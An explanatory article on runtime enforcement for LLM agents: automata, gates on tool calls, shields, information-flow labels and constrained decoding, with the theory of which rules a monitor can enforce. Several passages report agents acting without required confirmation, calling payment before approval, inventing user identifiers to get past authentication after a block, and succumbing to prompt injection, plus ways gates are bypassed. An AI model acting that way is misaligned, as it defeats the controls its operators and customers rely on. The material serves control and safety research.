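# What Protocol Automata Can Guarantee About an AI Model's Reasoning and Tool Use

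## Protocols, traces and the points where a model can be restricted

A protocol is a rule saying which events may occur in which order. Internet protocols fix the order of messages between computers, and a company's refund procedure fixes who must approve a refund before it is paid. Developers now impose such rules on large language models. They write each rule in a form a computer can check, usually an automaton, a grammar, a logical formula or a type, then run the model inside a program that compares each piece of output with the rule and can refuse it.

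The easier alternative is to write the rule into the model's instructions and trust the model to follow it. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) measured how well that works for an airline's customer-service agent, which must get an explicit "yes" from the customer before changing a booking. The simulated customers pushed back the first time the agent asked. An agent built on OpenAI's gpt-4.1, with the policy in its instructions, made changes without a "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks. Another agent on the same model had no access to the booking tools until the customer said "yes", and it made no unconfirmed changes.

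The theory is older than language models. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) introduced automata for exactly the policies that a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run, and programming-language researchers developed session types, which describe the order of messages in a conversation. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) used automata to make a model's text match a pattern with little extra computation. More recent systems restrict the actions of AI agents. For example, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor in Schneider's tradition at the point where an agent calls a tool.

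### From tokens to actions

A language model reads and writes tokens, chunks of text about the size of a short word or a piece of one. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of them; the list for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 entries. Given the tokens so far, $s_1, \dots, s_t$, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling program then draws the next token from that distribution $\alpha$, appends it to the sequence and calls the model again:

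$$\alpha = \mathrm{LLM}(s_1, \dots, s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim \mathrm{Categorical}(\alpha)$$

The loop ends at a special end token or at a length limit. The model only supplies the probabilities. Ordinary code draws each token from them, and a developer can change that code to exclude some tokens.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model, a tool runner, and a runtime that carries text between the two. The runtime sends the prompt to the model and gets text back, a step the paper calls Infer. It searches the text for a tool call, a tool's name with arguments, such as `propose_refund(amount=80)` (Invoke). The tool runner executes the call, which may change a database or move money (Execute). The runtime turns the result into text and adds it to the prompt (Feedback), and the cycle starts again. When the model's text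 contains no tool call, the runtime shows it to the user and stops (Terminate).

Only Execute changes the tools' records, and the model takes no part in it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called thinking or chain of thought. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes Claude using this text to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and drop what fails. The reasoning consists of generated tokens, like the rest of the output, and can also appear between tool calls. It changes nothing outside the conversation until the model answers or calls a tool. It may not faithfully describe the computation behind the answer.

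### Traces, labels and automata

To check a run against a rule, a program needs a trace, which is the sequence of events in that run. The designer chooses what counts as an event, such as a token, a reasoning step, a message or a tool call. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a system that plans and polices tool calls, the trace lists each tool, its arguments and its result. Kamath and colleagues also record facts about the tools' state just before each call, such as whether the customer paid for an order with a particular card. A rule can only refer to what the trace contains, so it can't require a refund to go back to the original card unless the trace records that card.

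Simple protocols ignore most of the record. They sort events into a few kinds and use only a symbol for each kind, called the event label. Someone has to write the code that assigns the labels, which is trivial for a tool that returns true or false but harder for a customer's message. In Sikaroudi's airline test, any message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" counted as a confirmation, and Sikaroudi concedes that "yes, but not that one" would pass. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a shield between an agent and its tools in which another language model translates text into labels.

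The machine that reads the labels is a finite automaton. In the textbook definition, which Willard and Louf use, it has five parts, $(Q, \Sigma, \delta, q_0, F)$:

- $Q$ is a finite set of states. The current state is all that the automaton retains of the past.
- $\Sigma$ is the alphabet, the set of labels.
- $\delta$ is the transition function. It takes the current state and the next label and gives the next state.
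- $q_0$ is the state in which every run starts.
- $F$ is the set of accepting states, where a run may properly end.

If $\delta$ has no entry for the current state and the next label, the trace breaks the protocol at that event. A finished trace conforms if every label had a transition and the last one led to an accepting state. An unfinished trace is still valid if some continuation of it conforms.

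### The refund agent

Sikaroudi introduces protocols with an agent that handles refunds. It must verify the customer's identity, propose an amount and obtain a human's approval. In the original, approval itself completes the refund; with payment split off as an event of its own, the automaton has six states, six labels and these transitions:

| Current state | Label | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | identity_ok | verified |
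| start | identity_failed | denied |
| verified | propose | awaiting_approval |
| awaiting_approval | approve | approved |
| awaiting_approval | reject | denied |
| approved | pay | refunded |

The accepting states are *refunded* and *denied*. The path to a refund runs from *start* through *verified*, *awaiting_approval* and *approved* to *refunded*. The automaton moves to *denied* instead if the identity check fails or the human rejects the proposal. It has no loops, so exactly three complete traces conform: a failed identity check; a successful check, a proposal and a rejection; and a successful check, a proposal, an approval and a payment.

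Suppose a customer asks for $80 back and all goes well.

1. The model calls `verify_identity` and the tool returns true. The label is identity_ok, and the automaton moves from *start* to *verified*.
2. The model calls `propose_refund(80)`. The label is propose, and the state becomes *awaiting_approval*.
3. A supervisor sees the question "Refund $80?" and clicks the approve button. The label is approve, and the state becomes *approved*. The label has to come from the button. In Sikaroudi's library the model can request this decision, but only a function that the application supplies can return it, so a sentence in which the model claims to have approval changes nothing.
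4. The model calls `pay(80)`. The label is pay, and the state becomes *refunded*. No transition leads out of that state, so a second payment would break the protocol.

Suppose the first two steps go as before, but the customer then gets impatient and writes that someone promised the money on the phone a week ago. The model immediately calls `pay(80)`. The automaton is in *awaiting_approval*, where the table has entries only for approve and reject. The trace identity_ok, propose, pay is therefore forbidden, and no later event can make it allowed.

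Whether the $80 is paid depends on whether the program running the automaton can only report violations or can also block them. A monitor reads the trace as it grows and reports whether it still fits the protocol. If it gets its events from a log of completed calls, it reports the violation after the money has gone. A gate is a monitor that can also withhold, block or replace an event before it takes effect. It sits between Invoke and Execute, returns an error to the model instead of a receipt, and leaves the automaton in *awaiting_approval*. The only events that took effect are then identity_ok and propose, which form the beginning of an allowed trace.

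Schneider's security automata can respond to a violation only by terminating the program. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002), added monitors that can suppress an action or insert others and let the program continue. Gates for agents mostly need this milder response, since a customer-service session that ends at the first wrong tool call is of little use.

No gate can control every event. It can block the call to `verify_identity`, but it cannot choose the result once the call has run, so the table needs entries for both success and failure. It also cannot make the supervisor click. It can prevent a payment from being made too early, but it cannot force one that is due.

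### Tokens, reasoning steps, tool calls

A developer can enforce a protocol at the sampling step, on the written reasoning, or on the tool calls and messages that leave the model. Each of these points exposes different information about the run.

Constrained decoding restricts the model at the sampling step. Before the model samples each token, the program sets to zero the probability of every token that cannot lead to an allowed output. Willard and Louf illustrate this with an automaton for decimal numbers and a toy vocabulary of five strings, "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, only "A" is excluded. After the model produces ".2", "A" is still excluded and a second decimal point would make the number invalid, so only "42" and "1" are allowed. The program has access to every token and can block any of them before it is written. It has no information about the identity check or the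 supervisor unless another program passes that information in.

It also needs the probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which, as Kamath and colleagues point out, commercial providers do not expose. Providers can run the technique for their customers. With the setting that Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes, a tool call always names a real tool, and a field for the number of passengers contains 2 and never "two". This guarantees that a call such as `pay(80)` has the right form, but not that the payment is due or that the amount is acceptable. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the schemas for these calls cannot state a minimum or maximum, so a developer who wants a $500 limit on refunds has to check it somewhere else.

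A protocol for the written reasoning might require the refund agent to quote the relevant policy, list the facts of the case and only then reach a decision. Someone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can read the reasoning tokens and check or constrain them like any others. Customers of a hosted model may have nothing to check. Anthropic never returns Claude's raw reasoning. Developers receive a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newer models, an empty field. Anthropic's output grammars do not cover the reasoning either, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that a request to write the reasoning into the answer, where a grammar would apply, may end in a refusal. Even with full access, a gate on the reasoning can only block steps in the text, so a model that has written every required step in the required order can still call `pay` too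 early.

The gate in the refund example works on tool calls. At this level, a program observes the tool's name, arguments and result, along with the messages if the designer includes them. It can prevent a bad call by leaving the tool off the list that the model receives for that turn, which is the main method in Sikaroudi's library. Alternatively, it can let the model propose any call and test it before execution. In the system by He and colleagues, the program adds the proposed call to the trace so far and blocks the call if the extended trace would violate a rule. *MENTOR* works at both this level and the sampling step, since one version of its shield masks the tokens of unsafe calls while the model is writing them.

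The gate has no access to the reasons behind a call and works without them, but every consequential event has to pass through it. Two kinds of event can easily bypass it. The first is a plain message, which can do harm without any tool call, as when an agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way before anyone has approved it. The second is a call to a tool that runs outside the application. Anthropic runs web searches and certain code on its own servers, and the application usually learns of such a call only when it receives the result. The developer can leave those tools switched off but ordinarily cannot vet their calls individually.

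### What the gate guarantees

If every event that the protocol governs has to pass the gate, the gate guarantees that the protocol allows every trace that gets through, whatever the model would have done without gating. For a run still in progress, "allows" means that the trace so far is the beginning of a conforming trace.

The proof is by induction. The empty trace is allowed. If the trace so far is allowed, the gate admits only events that keep it allowed, so the longer trace is allowed too. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so the guarantee holds however large or careful the model is and whatever the customer has persuaded it to attempt. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) likewise treats the model as an opaque component. Nobody can verify its internal reasoning, but a monitor can supervise its visible behavior.

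Test results agree with the proof, as they should. He and colleagues ran 207 tasks on each of four models and recorded no violations with their gate in place, while all four models broke the rules when given them only as instructions. Finding no violations with the gate in place mostly confirms that the software works. Sikaroudi makes the same point about the airline experiment, where a single test for a "yes" both opened the gate and scored the result.

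If a thief has the customer's password, the refund agent's identity check still returns true. The model proposes $80, a supervisor with forty requests in the queue clicks approve, and the agent pays. Every label is correct and the trace conforms. It would also conform if the supervisor approved $80 and the model then called `pay(8000)`, because both payments carry the label pay. A richer rule could compare the two amounts, but the hurried approval is harder to deal with. In *Agenra* (2026), a system for authorizing agents' tool calls, the monitor checks that an approval exists and uses it up, without checking the reviewer's judgment.

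The guarantee provides limited safety, partly because there are rules that no program can enforce, even in theory, if it can only watch a run and intervene.

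## Which rules can be enforced while a system runs

A company might want its refund agent to follow four rules: make no payment without approval, log every refund, answer every customer within three minutes, and never let a customer find out what is in the internal fraud file. A gate that can only watch the run and block events can fully enforce only the approval rule.

Schneider explained in 2000 why some rules cannot be enforced by any mechanism that observes a program's steps and terminates it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Such a mechanism has no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Compilers and theorem provers have some of this information because they analyze the code before it runs, so Schneider's limit does not apply to them.

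### Three conditions for a watching mechanism

Schneider defines a rule $P$ as any test on the set $\Pi$ of all runs a program can produce. A mechanism that only watches the program run can enforce such a rule only if three conditions hold.

The rule has to judge each run by itself. That is, there must be a test $\hat P$ on single traces such that

$$P(\Pi) \iff \forall \sigma \in \Pi:\ \hat P(\sigma)$$

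The mechanism only ever observes one run, so it cannot apply a rule that depends on how several runs compare.

A rejected beginning has to stay rejected, whatever follows. If $\tau$ is a finite trace and $\tau\sigma$ is the same trace continued by $\sigma$, then

$$\neg \hat P(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall \sigma:\ \neg \hat P(\tau\sigma)$$

Suppose instead that a rule rejected $\tau$ but accepted some longer trace starting with $\tau$. The program might stop right after $\tau$, and its run would then violate the rule. The mechanism therefore has to prevent $\tau$, which also prevents the longer trace that the rule accepts.

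Every violation has to show after finitely many events. If $\sigma[..i]$ stands for the first $i$ events of $\sigma$, then

$$\neg \hat P(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i:\ \neg \hat P(\sigma[..i])$$

An enforcement mechanism has to step in at a particular moment. If a run broke the rule but none of its finite beginnings did, the mechanism would have no moment at which to step in.

Now take any forbidden trace $\sigma$. By the last condition it has a forbidden finite beginning, and by the condition before it, nothing can repair that beginning:

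$$\neg \hat P(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \neg \hat P(\sigma[..i]\,\tau)$$

This is the definition of a safety property. Schneider proved that a mechanism that can only watch a single run and stop it can enforce only safety properties. "Safety" is a technical term here, so "The agent must never check a customer's identity before paying" is a safety property even though following it would be unsafe.

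Schneider's standard example is meant to stop downloaded code from leaking data. It forbids sending any message after reading a file, and its automaton has two states:

| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| no file read | anything except FileRead | no file read |
| no file read | FileRead | file read |
| file read | anything except Send | file read |

The program may send any number of messages before it first reads a file. After that, the table has no entry for Send, so an attempt to send ends the run.

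Unlike the refund agent's automaton, this one has no accepting states. It accepts any trace in which every step has a transition, whether the trace is finished, unfinished or infinite. The refund agent's gate enforces only the safety part of its protocol, because it cannot make a run reach *refunded* or *denied*. *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity* (2026) proves the corresponding result for finite traces and finite automata: a mechanism can enforce a rule without disturbing runs that obey it if and only if every beginning of an allowed trace is also allowed.

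Safety properties also combine easily. Two mechanisms running side by side enforce both rules, so the company can write one small automaton for approvals and another for daily limits.

### Why some safety properties still escape

The theorem does not imply that every safety property is enforceable, and Schneider gives a counterexample. "Nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource" is a safety property, because a delay past the limit cannot be undone. But a mechanism cannot enforce it by terminating the program, because time keeps passing. If the rule counts the program's execution steps instead of seconds, the mechanism can enforce it by halting the program, since a halted program takes no more steps.

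*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows that a mechanism that can stop every event can enforce a safety property exactly when the property allows the empty trace and a program can decide whether it allows any given finite trace. If the property did not allow the empty trace, it might forbid everything, including doing nothing, and the mechanism would then have no permitted output.

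*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this boundary to gates that block an agent's tool call and let the agent continue. Apart from the rule that no trace satisfies, such a gate can enforce exactly those safety properties whose allowed beginnings its automaton can recognize. The result assumes that the gate gets correct answers to questions such as "does this email contain personal data?"

### "Eventually" and "within five steps"

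"Every refund is eventually logged" is a liveness property. However long the log entry has been missing, the agent could still write it, so no finite trace breaks the rule for good:

$$\forall \sigma \text{ finite}\ \exists \tau:\ \hat P(\sigma\tau)$$

An agent might pay a refund and then answer emails forever, which the rule forbids. Before each email, the run could still end up following the rule, so a gate that leaves rule-abiding runs alone has to allow the email. It therefore allows every email, and so the whole forbidden run. Ray's proof for agents' gates follows this argument.

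The rule "one of the five events after a refund must be its log entry" is a safety property, because if five events pass without the log entry, no later event can undo the violation. A gate can enforce the rule by counting the events after the refund. If the first four don't include the log entry, the gate blocks everything except the log entry.

This still does not guarantee a log entry, because the agent can stop calling tools. The fifth event then never comes, and the rule remains unbroken. Schneider makes the same point with the example of a seller. Once the customer has paid, an automaton can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver, but the seller may do nothing. Someone who has the agent's whole plan before it starts can check that the plan includes the log entry, but a gate has to work without that information about future steps.

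Many practical rules mix safety and liveness. Every rule about single traces is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property, a result that Ligatti and colleagues take from Alpern and Schneider. For example, "pay after approval and not otherwise" combines "never pay without approval", which the gate enforces, with "once there is approval, pay", which it does not.

### Information flow

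The rule about the fraud file fails for a different reason. Suppose the agent reads the file and then writes to the customer, "Your refund needs another day." This message reveals the suspicion if the agent writes it only to people suspected of fraud, but it reveals nothing about the file if the agent would have written it whatever the file contained. The trace is identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires other runs that show what the agent would have written if the file had been different.

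A gate can even create a leak. Schneider notes that the set of all conceivable runs satisfies an information-flow rule, since nothing in that set correlates with anything else, but a smaller set may violate it, and a gate makes the set smaller. If the gate holds back a certain message only when the file contains a warning, a customer who knows this can infer the warning when the message doesn't arrive. Safety properties don't have this problem, because removing runs cannot break a rule that applies to each run separately.

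A gate can enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak, such as "No Send after FileRead". An agent that sends no messages after opening the fraud file cannot tell anyone what was in it. But the rule also blocks harmless messages, such as a receipt to the customer.

Recent systems for AI agents use a finer version of the same idea. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduces FIDES, a system that labels every piece of data by how secret and how trustworthy it is. According to *SPA* (2026), FIDES combines the labels of everything the planning model has been shown and blocks any tool call whose policy those combined labels violate. An agent that has read the fraud file might still be allowed to update it but not to email the customer. A gate can check this kind of rule on a single trace. The guarantee is for "explicit secrecy", which covers data passed on directly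 but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of action. On AgentDojo, a suite of agent tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data, FIDES completed a wide range of tasks with what its developers call a modest loss in utility.

How much such a rule blocks depends on how precisely the labels follow the data. Nobody can yet compute which parts of a language model's input influenced a given output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) warns that this leads to "label explosion", where every piece of data ends up with every label and tracking labels becomes pointless. FIDES reduces the problem by hiding selected data from the planning model, so the labels on that data do not spread to everything the model does afterwards.

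### Suppressing and inserting events

Ligatti and colleagues use the term "edit automaton" for a monitor that can suppress and insert events. They require any monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that a run which already obeys the rule comes out unchanged, or at least equivalent.

An edit automaton gets its extra power by pretending. To enforce "every refund is eventually logged", it could work as follows.

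1. The agent calls `pay(80)`. The automaton suppresses the call and behaves towards the agent as if the payment had gone through.
2. The agent carries on, and the automaton holds back whatever it does next as well.
3. The agent writes the log entry. The sequence now obeys the rule, so the automaton releases all of it in the original order.

If the log entry never comes, the automaton never lets the payment through. It therefore enforces a liveness property, which a mechanism that can only allow an event or halt the run cannot do.

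The rules within reach of this technique are the infinite renewal properties. An infinite run obeys such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do:

$$\hat P(\sigma) \iff \{\, i : \hat P(\sigma[..i]) \,\} \text{ is infinite} \qquad (\sigma \text{ infinite})$$

If a rule is a renewal property, a run that obeys it keeps reaching new points where the run so far also obeys it, and at each of these points the automaton can release what it has been holding. All safety properties and some liveness properties are renewal properties.

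A small change to a rule can take it out of this class. Suppose each log entry has to name its refund, and the agent always starts a new refund before logging the previous one: refund 1, refund 2, log 1, refund 3, log 2, and so on. The agent eventually logs every refund, but after the first refund at least one is always unlogged, so the automaton would hold everything back forever. Ligatti and colleagues use the same pattern, with resources that a program opens and closes, to show that general availability is not a renewal property. If every run ends, every rule is a renewal property, but the automaton may still have to hold back all the agent's work until the last event.

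The technique also assumes that the automaton can simulate the events it holds back. Ligatti and colleagues point out that it can't simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then determine whether to send it. It also can't safely delay an action whose effect depends on when it happens, or insert one that requires a secret key it lacks.

These limits rule out many of the cases that matter for agents. Ray considers the rule that every payment must later be confirmed, where payments are irreversible and a gate must decide on each call immediately. If the gate blocks the payment, it interferes with the run "pay, confirm", which obeys the rule. If it allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the rule is broken and the payment can't be undone. Letting the gate substitute a different call does not help, because a call with a different effect also changes the obedient run, and an equivalent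 payment could also go unconfirmed.

A developer who controls the log can handle the logging rule more simply by having the gate write the entry before it lets the payment through. The gate then enforces "no payment before its log entry", which is an ordinary safety property.

### Events that a gate can only observe

The clock in Schneider's counterexample is one of many events that a gate cannot stop. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, build this into the theory. They divide events into controllable ones, which the mechanism can prevent, and ones that are only observable. Two of their examples are rules about time, which they represent as a series of tick events:

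- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units.

A mechanism can observe ticks and failures but cannot block them. Both rules are safety properties, but the mechanism can enforce only the one about logins. A run can break that rule only at a login, which the mechanism can block. The delivery rule still permits a request followed by three ticks, but a fourth tick breaks it, and the mechanism cannot block that tick. The company's promise to answer every customer within three minutes has the same form as the delivery rule.

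Basin and colleagues therefore tighten the definition of a safety property. Every forbidden trace must have a beginning that no continuation can turn into an allowed trace and that does not end in an only-observable event. A rule is enforceable if and only if it meets this definition, it allows the empty trace, and a program can decide which finite traces are beginnings of allowed ones. Schneider's conditions were necessary but not sufficient.

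A developer can check whether a protocol is enforceable before anything runs. If the protocol is a deterministic finite automaton, the check looks for a state where an event that the gate can observe but not block leads to rejection. For finite automata in general, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so checking large ones may take impractically long. For automata with an unlimited stack, no algorithm can solve it. The refund protocol passes because it has entries for both results of the identity check and both of the supervisor's answers. If the developer adds a label for a customer withdrawing the request, which can happen at any time, every state needs an entry for it. Otherwise, the gate will eventually record a violation it could not prevent.

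Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, separate the ability to block an event from the ability to add one, which gives four kinds:

| Kind of event | Gate can block it | Gate can add it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | yes | yes | opening a file |
| Suppressible | yes | no | sending an email |
| Insertable | no | yes | a delay before a request |
| Only observable | no | no | a clock tick |

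All events are suppressible in Schneider's model and controllable in Ligatti and colleagues' model. Events that Basin and colleagues call controllable are classed as only suppressible in this table. In the refund agent, payments are only suppressible, because a gate should not create them. Log entries can be controllable. Customers' messages and tool results are only observable.

These classifications depend on how the developer connects the gate to the system. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which applies enforcement theory to European data-protection law, therefore states for each event whether the enforcer can observe, cause or suppress it. A rule that is unenforceable in one installation may be enforceable in another. If the gate can send messages itself, it can make the trace satisfy the three-minute promise by sending "We have received your request" just before the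 time runs out, although the customer still has no answer.

### Shields that look ahead

Many agents can always refuse to act. In Ray's model, a blocked call has no effect outside the conversation, so blocking never turns an acceptable trace into a forbidden one. But a car approaching a cliff has to brake early, because braking no longer helps once the next moment would take it over the edge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to explain why a gate sometimes has to plan. The planning gate, called a shield, is computed in advance as the solution of a game.

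1. A program combines the rule's automaton with a rough finite model of the environment. Each state $g$ of the game records the state of both.
2. In each round the environment picks an observation $l$, such as the level of a water tank, and the agent then picks an action $a$. The next state is $\delta(g, l, a)$.
3. The program deletes the states that break the rule. Then it deletes every state in which some observation leaves the agent with no action except ones leading to deleted states, and repeats this until nothing changes. The states that remain form the winning region $W$.
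4. At run time the shield permits exactly the actions that stay inside the winning region, $\{a \mid \delta(g, l, a) \in W\}$.

In one water-tank example, the tank must stay below 100 liters. An open valve lets in up to two liters per second and, once opened, must stay open for three seconds. The shield keeps the valve from opening when the level is above 93 liters, because with no outflow, three seconds of inflow could raise the tank from 94 liters to 100, but from 93 only to 99. A gate that checked only the current level would open the valve at 98 liters, and the three-second rule would then keep it from closing the valve in time to prevent an overflow.

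A shield is proven always to permit at least one action, and to forbid an action only if the environment, as modeled, might then make a violation unavoidable. Both proofs depend on the model of the environment. If the valve can let in three liters per second, which is more than the model allows, the proofs no longer apply.

An office agent can face the same problem once it has deadlines. Suppose it must pay approved refunds the same day, total payments are capped at $5,000 a day, and it has already paid out $4,950. If a supervisor approves another $80 refund, the agent must either exceed the cap or miss the deadline. A shield would hold back the proposed refund before it reached the supervisor. It would also need to be able to make approved payments itself, in case the model didn't. Without deadlines, a simpler check is enough, such as the one in Sikaroudi's library, which rejects any protocol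 containing a state from which no outcome is reachable.

Language models now drive some shielded systems. In *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated spoken-style commands into movements of a simulated four-legged robot, and a shield computed beforehand replaced movements that would break rules such as "never gallop on slippery ground". The computation allows for the worst terrain and wind in its model, so if these can force a violation whatever the robot does, no shield exists for the rules as written. Over 480 runs of 1,000 steps, the commands led to 495 violations without the shield and none with it. The shield took about 0.1 milliseconds per step, compared with 3.6 milliseconds for the model. These results come from simulations in which the environment stayed within the limits that the shield's model assumed.

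### A gate that forbids everything

In a separate test of *SafeTap* with odd commands such as "Show us how nervous you are", the shield intervened in about 7% of steps, and the robot's average speed setting fell from 10.95 to 7.08. A shield that never let the robot move would also have prevented galloping. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule never violates the original one, and that the strictest rule permits nothing. Because of this vacuity problem, a gate can record no violations and still be useless.

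Soundness alone does not exclude such a gate, which is why *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) calls soundness a relatively weak constraint. Transparency excludes a gate that blocks more than the rule requires, but it does not help if the rule itself is too strict. For example, "only the empty trace is allowed" is a safety property, and a gate that blocks everything enforces it soundly and transparently. A guarantee therefore needs a second claim about what the rule still permits. For the refund agent, it could claim that a successful identity check, a proposal, an approval and a payment, in that order, always get through.

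The problem gets worse when a rule depends on a judgment that software can get wrong, such as whether a request is malicious. Ray had 23 models score 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of them malicious, and used a statistical method to set each model's blocking threshold so that it would miss at most 5% of malicious instructions. All 23 thresholds blocked every instruction, partly because each was set using only half of the 35 malicious examples, and the method needs at least 19 to certify a 5% limit without blocking everything. With a 10% target, the threshold for Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

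Ray also ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes with each of two gates and with none:

| | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| Lighter gate | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| Stricter gate | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

The lighter gate's effect on attacks was not statistically significant. The stricter gate clearly reduced successful attacks, but it also cut the number of completed tasks by more than a quarter. Blocking also changed what the agent did next. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks but led to 5 others that did not succeed without it. Ray proves that, because blocking changes the agent's later actions, data from ungated runs cannot in general predict how a gated agent will behave, however much of it there is.

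Even a correct refusal is of limited use if the agent cannot find a permitted alternative. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) tested customer-service agents on $\tau$-bench, which has explicit company policies. The checks intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of episodes, but the agents often ran out of turns before finding an acceptable action. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, the models invented user identifiers to get past authentication and tried other forbidden routes after a block. Transparency does not help here because it only covers runs that obey the rules from the start. One remedy is to let a human approve exceptions. *Flowsh* (2026), which tracks information flow in an agent's command line, warns that blocking without this option can stop agents from finishing harmless work.

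Gates do not always lower task success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a benchmark on which they raised both task success and compliance. The benchmark scored the final state of the records, and its tools would carry out actions that the policy forbade. An agent that took such an action corrupted the records without detecting it and could no longer complete the task. When the gate blocked the action, the agent could still complete the task.

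## Restricting tokens with a grammar

When a gate blocks a tool call, the model may need several turns to find a permitted one. Blocking a token causes much less delay, because the sampling program already has the probabilities of all the other tokens and can pick an allowed one immediately. The sampling program also controls every event in its trace, which a gate on tool calls does not. Constrained decoding uses these advantages to make the model's text match a pattern, a grammar or, in newer systems, the typing rules of a programming language.

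### The masking loop

Let $L$ be the set of allowed outputs and $y_{<t}$ the tokens written so far. The program should allow a token $v$ next only if the text can still become an allowed output:

$$C(y_{<t}) = \{\, v : \text{some output in } L \text{ begins with } y_{<t}\,v \,\}$$

If an automaton describes $L$, finding these tokens takes only a table lookup. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, give this loop for an automaton that reads tokens:

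1. The program puts the automaton in its start state.
2. The model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary.
3. The program looks up which tokens have a transition out of the current state. It allows the end token only in an accepting state.
4. It sets the score of every other token to $-\infty$, which makes the token's probability zero. This step is called masking.
5. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the model gave token $v$ the probability $p(v)$, the new probability is $p(v) / \sum_{u \in C} p(u)$.
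6. It samples a token, follows that token's transition to the next state and returns to step 2, unless the token was the end token.

The lookup in step 3 gives the right answer only if the automaton has no dead ends, which are states that cannot reach an accepting state. A compiler therefore has to remove all such states before generation starts.

### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

People write grammars in terms of symbols such as a function name, a bracket or a number, but tokens often cross the boundaries between these symbols. For example, the vocabulary of Google's Gemma models has a token that contains a full stop, a quotation mark and a closing bracket.

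Suppose the refund agent's payment call must consist of `pay(`, one or more digits, and `)`. A toy vocabulary has ten tokens besides the end token: "pay", "pay(", "(", "(8", "8", "0", "80", "0)", ")" and "I". Three of them, "pay(", "(8" and "0)", straddle two symbols. The automaton that reads tokens has these transitions:

| Current state | Token | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| nothing written | pay | name written |
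| nothing written | pay( | bracket open |
| name written | ( | bracket open |
| name written | (8 | in the amount |
| bracket open | 8, 0 or 80 | in the amount |
| bracket open | 0) | call complete |
| in the amount | 8, 0 or 80 | in the amount |
| in the amount | 0) or ) | call complete |

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "I", 0.2 to "pay" and 0.1 to "pay(", the program masks "I" and raises the other two to 2/3 and 1/3. The model can write `pay(80)` as any of eight token sequences, such as "pay(" + "80" + ")" or "pay" + "(8" + "0)".

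The developer supplies an ordinary automaton that reads characters, and software builds this table from it. Koo and colleagues add a transducer, an automaton that produces output as it reads. It reads tokens and writes their characters, so when it reads "(8", it writes "(" and then "8". A standard operation called composition feeds this output into the character automaton and merges the two machines into one. The merged automaton has a transition for a token wherever the character automaton can read all of that token's characters in a row. The token "(8" therefore leads from *name written* to *in the amount* without special code for straddling.

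If $D(x)$ is the text that a token sequence $x$ spells, $A_R$ the character automaton for a rule $R$, and $A_{R \circ V}$ its composition with the transducer for vocabulary $V$, then Koo and colleagues prove that

$$A_{R \circ V} \text{ accepts } x \iff A_R \text{ accepts } D(x)$$

Willard and Louf had already adapted character automata to tokens with their own indexing algorithm. Composition gives the same kind of result, and programmers have spent decades making it fast. In tests by Koo and colleagues, composition compiled rules roughly 7,000 times as fast as Willard and Louf's software. A rule for an object in JSON, a common format for structured data, took a few milliseconds instead of tens of seconds, so a developer can compile a new rule for every request.

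Forbidding all straddling tokens would make the decoder simpler, but Koo and colleagues show with a small example that it can also make the decoder choose the wrong call. In their example, a model gives `foo(123)` a probability of 0.4 when spelled with a straddling token and 0.2 when spelled without one. For `bar(456)`, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3. Overall, `foo(123)` is more likely, by 0.6 to 0.4, but if the decoder allows only spellings without straddling tokens, `bar(456)` wins by 0.3 to 0.2.

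Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems with answers in JSON. The model Mistral 7B solved 41.5% of them without constraints, 30.8% with a decoder that ignored straddling tokens and 41.8% with one that allowed them. In one of their examples, the model's preferred token combined a space with a quotation mark. The cruder decoder offered the two only separately, and the model wrote a tab instead, followed by more text that it would normally have found unlikely. (A format can also lower accuracy by leaving no room for reasoning, which is a separate problem.)

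### Nested formats

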